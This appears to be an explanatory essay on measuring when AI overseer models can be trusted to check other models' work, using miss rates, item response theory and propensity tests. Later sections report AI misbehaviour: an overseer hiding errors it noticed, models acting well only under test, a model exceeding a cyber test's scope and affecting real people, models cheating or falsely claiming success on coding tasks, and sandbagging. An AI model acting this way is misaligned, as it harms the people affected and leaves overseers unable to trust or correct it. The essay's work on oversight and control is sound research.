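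If one change in 20 contains a bug, people must review about 600 changes to find 30 bugs and 6,000 to find 300. A company that already pays for these reviews can run the overseer alongside them at little extra cost. This comparison only measures the overseer's performance on bugs that people catch, so its true miss rate may be higher. Planted errors are quicker to collect but can be easier to notice, as the hardware test showed.

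These numbers apply to each domain separately, so a profile of ten domains needs about 300 test errors for a limit of 0.10 and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.01. The errors also have to be varied, since the supervisor learns little more from 30 versions of the same bug than from one.

### When person-fit flags a domain

Even a domain with a low miss rate can contain a weak spot. Suppose the overseer misses six of 300 web page bugs, or 2%, and all six are among the 40 that involve dates. Its miss rate for date bugs is 15%, above the limit. If other overseers easily catch these bugs, a person-fit statistic would probably flag the pattern.

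The flag is a reason to withhold the 2% score, which is accurate only for the test's mix of bugs. The supervisor should first check the answer key for the missed items and run them again. If the failures are real and have something in common, the supervisor can split the domain and test each part on new errors, because almost any set of misses will seem to have something in common after the fact. Until the results are in, people should review the changes that involve dates.

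When the missed items have nothing obvious in common, the supervisor has no way to split the domain and must either keep human reviews or run a larger test whose mix of errors closely matches the real work. Even when splitting is possible, every new part needs its own sample, so further splitting is worthwhile only while it could save more effort than the extra testing takes.

If a model catches all 30 errors in a test, person-fit statistics can't flag its pattern of answers as unusual, because only one pattern gives a perfect score. The case for delegating the check then depends entirely on how many errors the test included and how varied they were.

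Subject matter alone may be a poor way to define a domain. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that success at predicting some fields in the data often did not carry over to another. The models were predicting rather than checking work, but the result suggests that an overseer's miss rate may not apply to everything in a subject.

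### The value of knowing where a model is reliable

Gans uses a mathematical model to work out what users gain from knowing where an AI is reliable. All tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer changes along it like a random walk, so neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them. For a task in a gap of length X, at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is:

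Error = d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at the ends of the gap and largest in the middle. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ long. But, as in the bridge example, long gaps contain more of the tasks, so the average gap around a task is 2/λ. This raises the average error from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ).

Relying on an answer is worth 1 − error/q to the user, where q is the largest error they can tolerate, and not using the AI is worth 0. A user who knows only the average error has to use the AI for every task or none, and should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who knows the error for each task uses the AI whenever the error is below q.

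When q is exactly 1/(3λ), using the AI for everything gains nothing on average. Gans's formulas imply that, in this case, a user who could see the local errors would rely on the AI for about 62% of tasks and gain about a third of the value of perfect answers. Seeing the local errors helps less as the AI becomes more reliable relative to what the user can tolerate. A capability profile is less detailed because it averages over each domain, but the same reasoning suggests that it is most useful when an overseer's average miss rate is near or above the limit.

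Users have to learn local reliability by testing. Gans assumes that they expect a model to be similarly reliable on similar tasks, and that they test where they are least certain. After t tests, the greatest remaining uncertainty is at most roughly proportional to γ/t, where γ measures the most that t tests could reveal about reliability. When tasks vary in only a few ways, γ grows slowly and a modest number of tests is enough. When they vary in many ways, the same precision may take far more tests. Gans calls this a speed limit on learning, but the theorem only caps the remaining uncertainty, so users could learn faster.

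This favours delegating narrow, standardised checks first. But the results are purely theoretical and may understate jaggedness. In the theory, tasks that are very close together on the line always have similar expected errors, whereas a real model may pass one of two nearly identical prompts and fail the other.

### How people generalise from a model's successes

Without a profile, supervisors must rely on what they have seen a model do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people generalise from such experience. They showed people a language model's answer to one question and asked whether it changed their expectations about another. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks and trained a program to predict them.

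Vafa and colleagues compare two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is better, yet it may make more mistakes in use, because people who see it solve advanced problems will also give it single-variable calculus problems, which it can't do.

The researchers then compared the predicted expectations with the results of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched expectations best of the eight for users who would deploy a model they thought had at least a 50% chance of being right, but worst for users who required 99%. But the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so this is weak evidence that stronger models mislead careful users more. All eight models are also now old.

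People may also expect an AI's abilities to be more even than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on four topics and estimated the scores of a teammate, either another person or an AI. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions out of 12 right than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. In an item response model of the estimates, participants also appeared to expect the AI's performance to vary less between topics. Feedback improved the estimates, but after 16 rounds participants still rated accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than similarly accurate people.

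*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people judged AI by what is hard for humans. Participants treated a failure on a task that is easy for humans, or a success on a hard one, as strong evidence about the AI's overall performance. A supervisor who did the same might trust an overseer because it proved a difficult theorem, or reject one because of a silly mistake irrelevant to the job.

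The evidence from a newer experiment is less clear. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed to draw one, three or five of ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. They were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

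These participants responded mainly to the number of errors. A supervisor who did the same would in effect be using an average miss rate. More experience may not correct such impressions, since *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people can keep misjudging an AI's capability despite repeated use. None of the experiments involved choosing an overseer, but they give supervisors a good reason to set miss-rate limits before looking at an overseer's results.

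### Matching profiles to jobs

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic way to match models to work. It profiles six Google and OpenAI models on eight broad abilities, including language, planning and keeping track of objects. The profiles are based on 19,535 benchmark questions, with demand ratings similar to ADeLe's.

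Separately, 410 employees in six types of job described what their work required. Each chose the five most important activities from a list of 18, then divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. Checking was one of the 18, and it ranked third in importance overall. The researchers combined the two sets of results into a suitability score, S:

ln S = Σ w ln θ

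Here θ is the model's level on one ability, and w is that ability's share of the importance points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. The ranking barely changed because employees gave the most weight to the same few abilities for nearly every activity. The profiles were therefore little more useful than an overall ranking for choosing the best model. They might be more useful for narrower tasks, such as checking a particular kind of database change.

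The suitability score can't replace a miss rate. Employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demanded, so the score doesn't estimate the chance of success. Prunty and colleagues intend it for choosing which systems to pilot.

Like multidimensional IRT, the score lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a check depends 80% on language and 20% on tracking objects. A model with ln θ values of 5 for language and 1 for object tracking scores 4.2, while a model with 4 for each gets 4.0. The higher-scoring model could still fail whenever it had to track an object. The researchers provide a setting that gives more weight to the weakest ability, which would suit checks that require every ability.

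Prunty and colleagues' profiling method recovered the relative strengths of 20 simulated models well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulated answers followed the same assumptions as the analysis, and the team has not yet compared the suitability scores with performance at work. For now, a supervisor could use profile matching to choose which overseers and domains to test first, then use the measured miss rates to decide what to delegate.

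### Tasks outside every tested domain

On a new kind of task, the overseer has no measured miss rate to put into the rule. Unless errors would do too little harm to justify human review, people should by default keep checking the work alongside the overseer. The supervisor can delegate once the overseer has faced enough errors to estimate its miss rate. If people can't check the work and a missed error would do serious harm, the supervisor should consider not using the work.

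Supervisors also need a way to recognise new tasks. They could define each tested domain in advance by the type of work, the language, the tools, the kinds of error and the model that produced the work. A change in any of these would require a new test, even if the task looked familiar.

Predictions can help a supervisor decide what to test first. ADeLe's demand ratings were moderately good at predicting which questions a model would get right on an unfamiliar benchmark. A supervisor could also ask the overseer how well it expects to do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The models could not reason at length before estimating, and they were predicting their success at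 solving problems, not at checking work. An overseer's low estimate could still be a useful warning, but a high estimate doesn't justify delegating a check to it.

### Do profiles expire too quickly?

A leading model may have a successor within months, as GPT-6 Astra did, so a profile could be out of date before it has paid for itself. However, much of the work behind a profile carries over to a new overseer, including the list of domains, the cost of errors and the test items. Prunty and colleagues similarly point out that job requirements change much more slowly than AI does. At $1 per check, running a new overseer on 300 flawed and 300 sound changes would cost $600. The company could also keep its old overseer until the new one passed, if the old one was still available.

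Replacing the overseen model is a bigger problem, because stronger models tend to make errors that are harder for the same overseer to catch. Testing an overseer on errors from an older model could therefore make it look better than it is, so the supervisor would need to collect errors from the new model.

Whether this is worth the expense depends on the amount of work. In our example, people must review about 600 changes to find 30 new bugs. If the company makes 10,000 web page changes before the next release, it can delegate the other 9,400 and save $40 on each, or $376,000. If it makes only 500, the next release will arrive before the test is complete, and people should keep reviewing them. The objection therefore holds only for domains with little work, and planted errors would lower the amount of work needed to justify the test.

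When the overseer is updated, a supervisor must also decide which domains to retest. Gans assumes that an update never makes an AI less reliable at any task. If that holds, existing approvals remain safe, and the main risk is failing to notice improvements. Users who avoid the AI for some tasks never find out that it has become good at them, so a supervisor should retest the domains that an earlier version failed.

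Real updates may be less safe, since the newer models that ADeLe profiled were not better on every ability, and online services can change a model without renaming it. Supervisors should also retest the domains they have already delegated, starting with those where a missed error would do the most harm.

Between releases, people can audit a random sample of the changes that the overseer accepts. If 5% of changes contain bugs and the miss-rate limit is 0.10, no more than about one change in 200 should contain a missed bug. By the 3/n rule, finding no bugs in 600 audited changes would support that limit, at least for the kinds of bug that people can find.

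## What can a capability profile not show about trust?

A capability profile shows what a model can do, but a supervisor also needs to know what it will do. An overseer has to notice an error and then report it, so its catch rate depends on both:

Catch rate = chance of noticing an error × chance of reporting an error it has noticed

An overseer that notices 76% of errors and reports them all has the same catch rate as one that notices 95% and reports 80% of those. A test that only counts catches can't show whether an overseer lacked the ability to notice the other 24% or noticed some of them and didn't report them.

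An overseer may also report the errors it notices at a different rate in ordinary work than in a test. Suppose it notices 95% of errors in both settings, but reports all of those in the test and only half of them in ordinary work. The test gives a catch rate of 95%, while the rate in ordinary work is about 48%. Person-fit statistics are unlikely to reveal such a uniform change.

A propensity is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, and a very capable model can have a troubling one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately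 allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. A capability profile would record how often the model retrieved the data, but not what else it did during the test.

### Measuring tendencies

Item response theory assumes that more ability always improves the chance of success. Tendencies often work differently, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

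P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity. The first logistic function is small when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. The other two terms depend on r, which is half the width of the band:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The first of these makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, and the second makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. At the limits, the chance is close to 0.5.

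For example, suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is best, because it is worth $15 on average. A reckless model would choose the 1% chance of $500, and a timid one would take the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues place the ideal band for this item between −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. If a is 1, the chance of success is 100% for a model at −1, 54% for a model at −3 or 1, and 4% for a model at 3.

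If more of a tendency never does harm, the upper limit becomes infinite and the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model. The same mathematics can therefore describe both abilities and propensities.

An overseer's readiness to raise an alarm seems to have an ideal range. An overseer that is too reluctant will miss errors, and one that is too ready will reject sound work, as GPT-4.1 did with most of the sound designs in Mahmud's hardware test. Honest reporting may not need an upper limit. These claims about alarms and honesty are inferences, because the researchers tested four other tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge.

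The researchers wrote about 250 easy questions for each tendency, so that failures would reflect behaviour more than ability. GPT-4.1 estimated the ideal band for each question from a written rubric. They then instructed 12 models to show each tendency at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and estimated the models' propensities from their answers. The estimates followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. The exception was introversion, where only four of the 12 models reached that level.

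Adding propensity ratings also helped slightly to predict which questions a model would get right. On 360 questions, half of them with accompanying text that did not contain the answer, the 18 ADeLe demand levels alone gave an average AUROC of about 0.68. Adding a rating for the temptation to answer without knowing raised it by about 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, ratings for three tendencies raised AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor and by 0.0015 when it was not. The smaller gain could easily be chance. These predictors used ratings of the questions, not the models' own measured propensities, so the results support the ratings more directly than the propensity estimates.

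The models also had no reason to hide their tendencies, which is a larger problem for oversight. A model can't easily fake the ability to solve a difficult problem, but if it recognises a test, it can behave well until the test ends. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as intended, but training may have taught the models only to do well on these benchmarks.

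### Misleading research without bad intent

An honest overseer can still mislead its supervisor. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes this case about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The paper describes a hypothetical series of AI agents, each of which helps people study whether its successor is safe. The research ends in an estimate of the chance that the successor is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

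Some of this research has no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results mean. Agents that learn from people's judgements will also learn the mistakes in them. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the first sign of one might be a dangerous model that developers have already deployed.

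People also make mistakes in this research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. They report no experiments of their own, so their argument depends on how well other evidence supports their reasons.

Bowkis and colleagues expect uncaught errors to collect where reviewers are weakest. This must be partly true, because the errors left after a review are the ones the reviewer missed. Training agents to win reviewers' approval could strengthen the pattern, and in the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, errors persisted in a verifier's blind region. Bowkis and colleagues also point to company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, though, and the researchers accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to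 catch. Human authors also write to satisfy reviewers, so agents differ from them in degree.

A capability profile could show where reviewers, human or AI, miss the most errors, so that a supervisor can arrange extra checks. But it requires test items with known answers, which this kind of research mostly lacks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for studying the problem: work that experts can judge but other people can't, and finished research too recent to be in a model's training data. Either could also supply items for testing an overseer.

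The evidence is more mixed on whether agents' errors will look unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to a model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Chatbots and students also struggled with different chemistry questions. But in an earlier study, people mistook most of the model-written Java programs for students' work. In moral explanations, missing steps were the hardest errors for both people and models to notice. Some unfamiliar errors may also be easy to notice because they are so odd.

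A profile could test this premise more directly than the others. A supervisor could give people and models the same real agent errors and compare how often each group noticed each one. Checking for errors that people usually miss and models usually catch would be a good task to delegate to models. If both groups missed the same errors, a new method of checking would be more useful than another reviewer.

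The third concern is that agents' errors are correlated, because the agents share training data, methods and often an underlying model. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 5%. Writing more papers based on the same assumption would not bring that chance below 5%.

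There is good evidence that models share mistakes on questions with known answers, as with the nine judges that were worth about two independent ones. It is less clear how far this extends to research conclusions. Item-by-item results could show a supervisor which overseers tend to fail together, but they would not reveal an assumption shared by a whole body of research. Comparing overseers two at a time could also miss some dependence. Bowkis and colleagues note that the uncertainties in a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are correlated.

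They add that agents may produce more research than people have time to review, and eventually arguments that nobody can follow. A profile could help ration reviewers' time, but it couldn't help with those arguments because nobody could write the answer key.

### The case for conditional delegation

People who favour delegating alignment research accept many of these dangers, but they think relying on human researchers alone is dangerous too. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety work still depends on people, there may not be enough time to make the new systems safe.

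Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check using experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. Examples include testing whether a training method reduces cheating or whether an auditing technique finds a hidden objective. People have a fairly good record of judging this sort of work in other sciences. Their record is worse for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, where reviewers must rely mostly on thought and argument.

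The checkable research could then improve methods for judging the rest, even though it is where a supervisor least needs an AI overseer. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can reproduce the results with the model's help. They could also train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, as evidence of how it might do on problems of difficulty 3, which nobody can grade.

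Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A manager's code review may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is good enough if the manager has other reasons to believe the employee is honest. Similarly, an overseer's catch rate on ordinary errors is more useful when there is independent evidence that the overseen model isn't hiding its errors and that the overseer reports what it finds.

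The main disagreement is about how much research can be checked. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even seemingly clear-cut tasks involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a model's actions. Carlsmith agrees that experiments need interpretation, but replies that rival interpretations usually make further predictions that researchers can test. That is a good reason to start with experiments, but it gives less support to the final step of combining all the results into one judgement of risk. Carlsmith accepts that this step is partly conceptual.

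*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what models would need before people could let them do nearly all of this work, including making strategic decisions. The capability profile, one of two it describes, includes skill at solving messy conceptual problems, anticipating safety issues and making good decisions when feedback is poor. A model would not have to be better than people at everything, because its strengths could make up for some weaknesses, but its abilities and judgement should be comparable to those of top human experts in safety research.

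The alignment profile requires a model to accept correction and shutdown, avoid seeking power for itself, and make a real effort on tasks that nobody can check, all through the equivalent of years of work. Redwood Research assumes for this discussion that other methods have already ruled out scheming, so the capability and alignment profiles are not a complete test of whether a model can be trusted.

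Deference can also be partial. If a model met the standard for everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later model was ready. This resembles the domain-by-domain delegation that a capability profile makes possible, except that the model must also meet a requirement about its behaviour in each domain.

Redwood Research expects behavioural tests to provide useful evidence but not a high level of assurance. The tests have to predict behaviour on tasks that are larger, riskier and harder to check than the test tasks. It can also be unclear whether a model failed to use an ability or never had it, so the two profiles may be hard to measure separately. Redwood considers deferring to models in a rush hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but thinks it may be the best option left if that time isn't available.

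### When a weakness is reassuring

So far, a gap in a model's abilities has been a reason for caution, but it can also be a reason to worry less about the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether misalignment in its models could lead to catastrophic harm. Part of its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The other parts are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

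METR, an outside evaluation group, has also reviewed the report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It based this review on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing.

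Reassurance based on limited ability may not last. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. METR agreed that the risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The same gap in a model's capabilities can make it both safer and less useful for oversight. A model that loses track of what has happened during long tasks would find it difficult to carry out a long, covert plan. It would also be a poor monitor of other agents, because it might not connect a harmless-looking action with one taken hours earlier. Similarly, a model that can't recognise a well-hidden flaw in a program probably can't hide one that well either, though these are different skills and a supervisor would have to test both. If a new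 version closes the gap, it may qualify as an overseer, but there is also one less reason to consider it safe. The supervisor should then review the safeguards on the model as well as which checks to delegate to it.

A low score is enough reason not to use a model as an overseer, but an argument that the model is safe because of that score also needs evidence that the weakness is real. The model may have underperformed on purpose. In that case, a supervisor who rejects it as an overseer loses only a useful checker, but one who concludes that it can't do harm could be making a very serious mistake.
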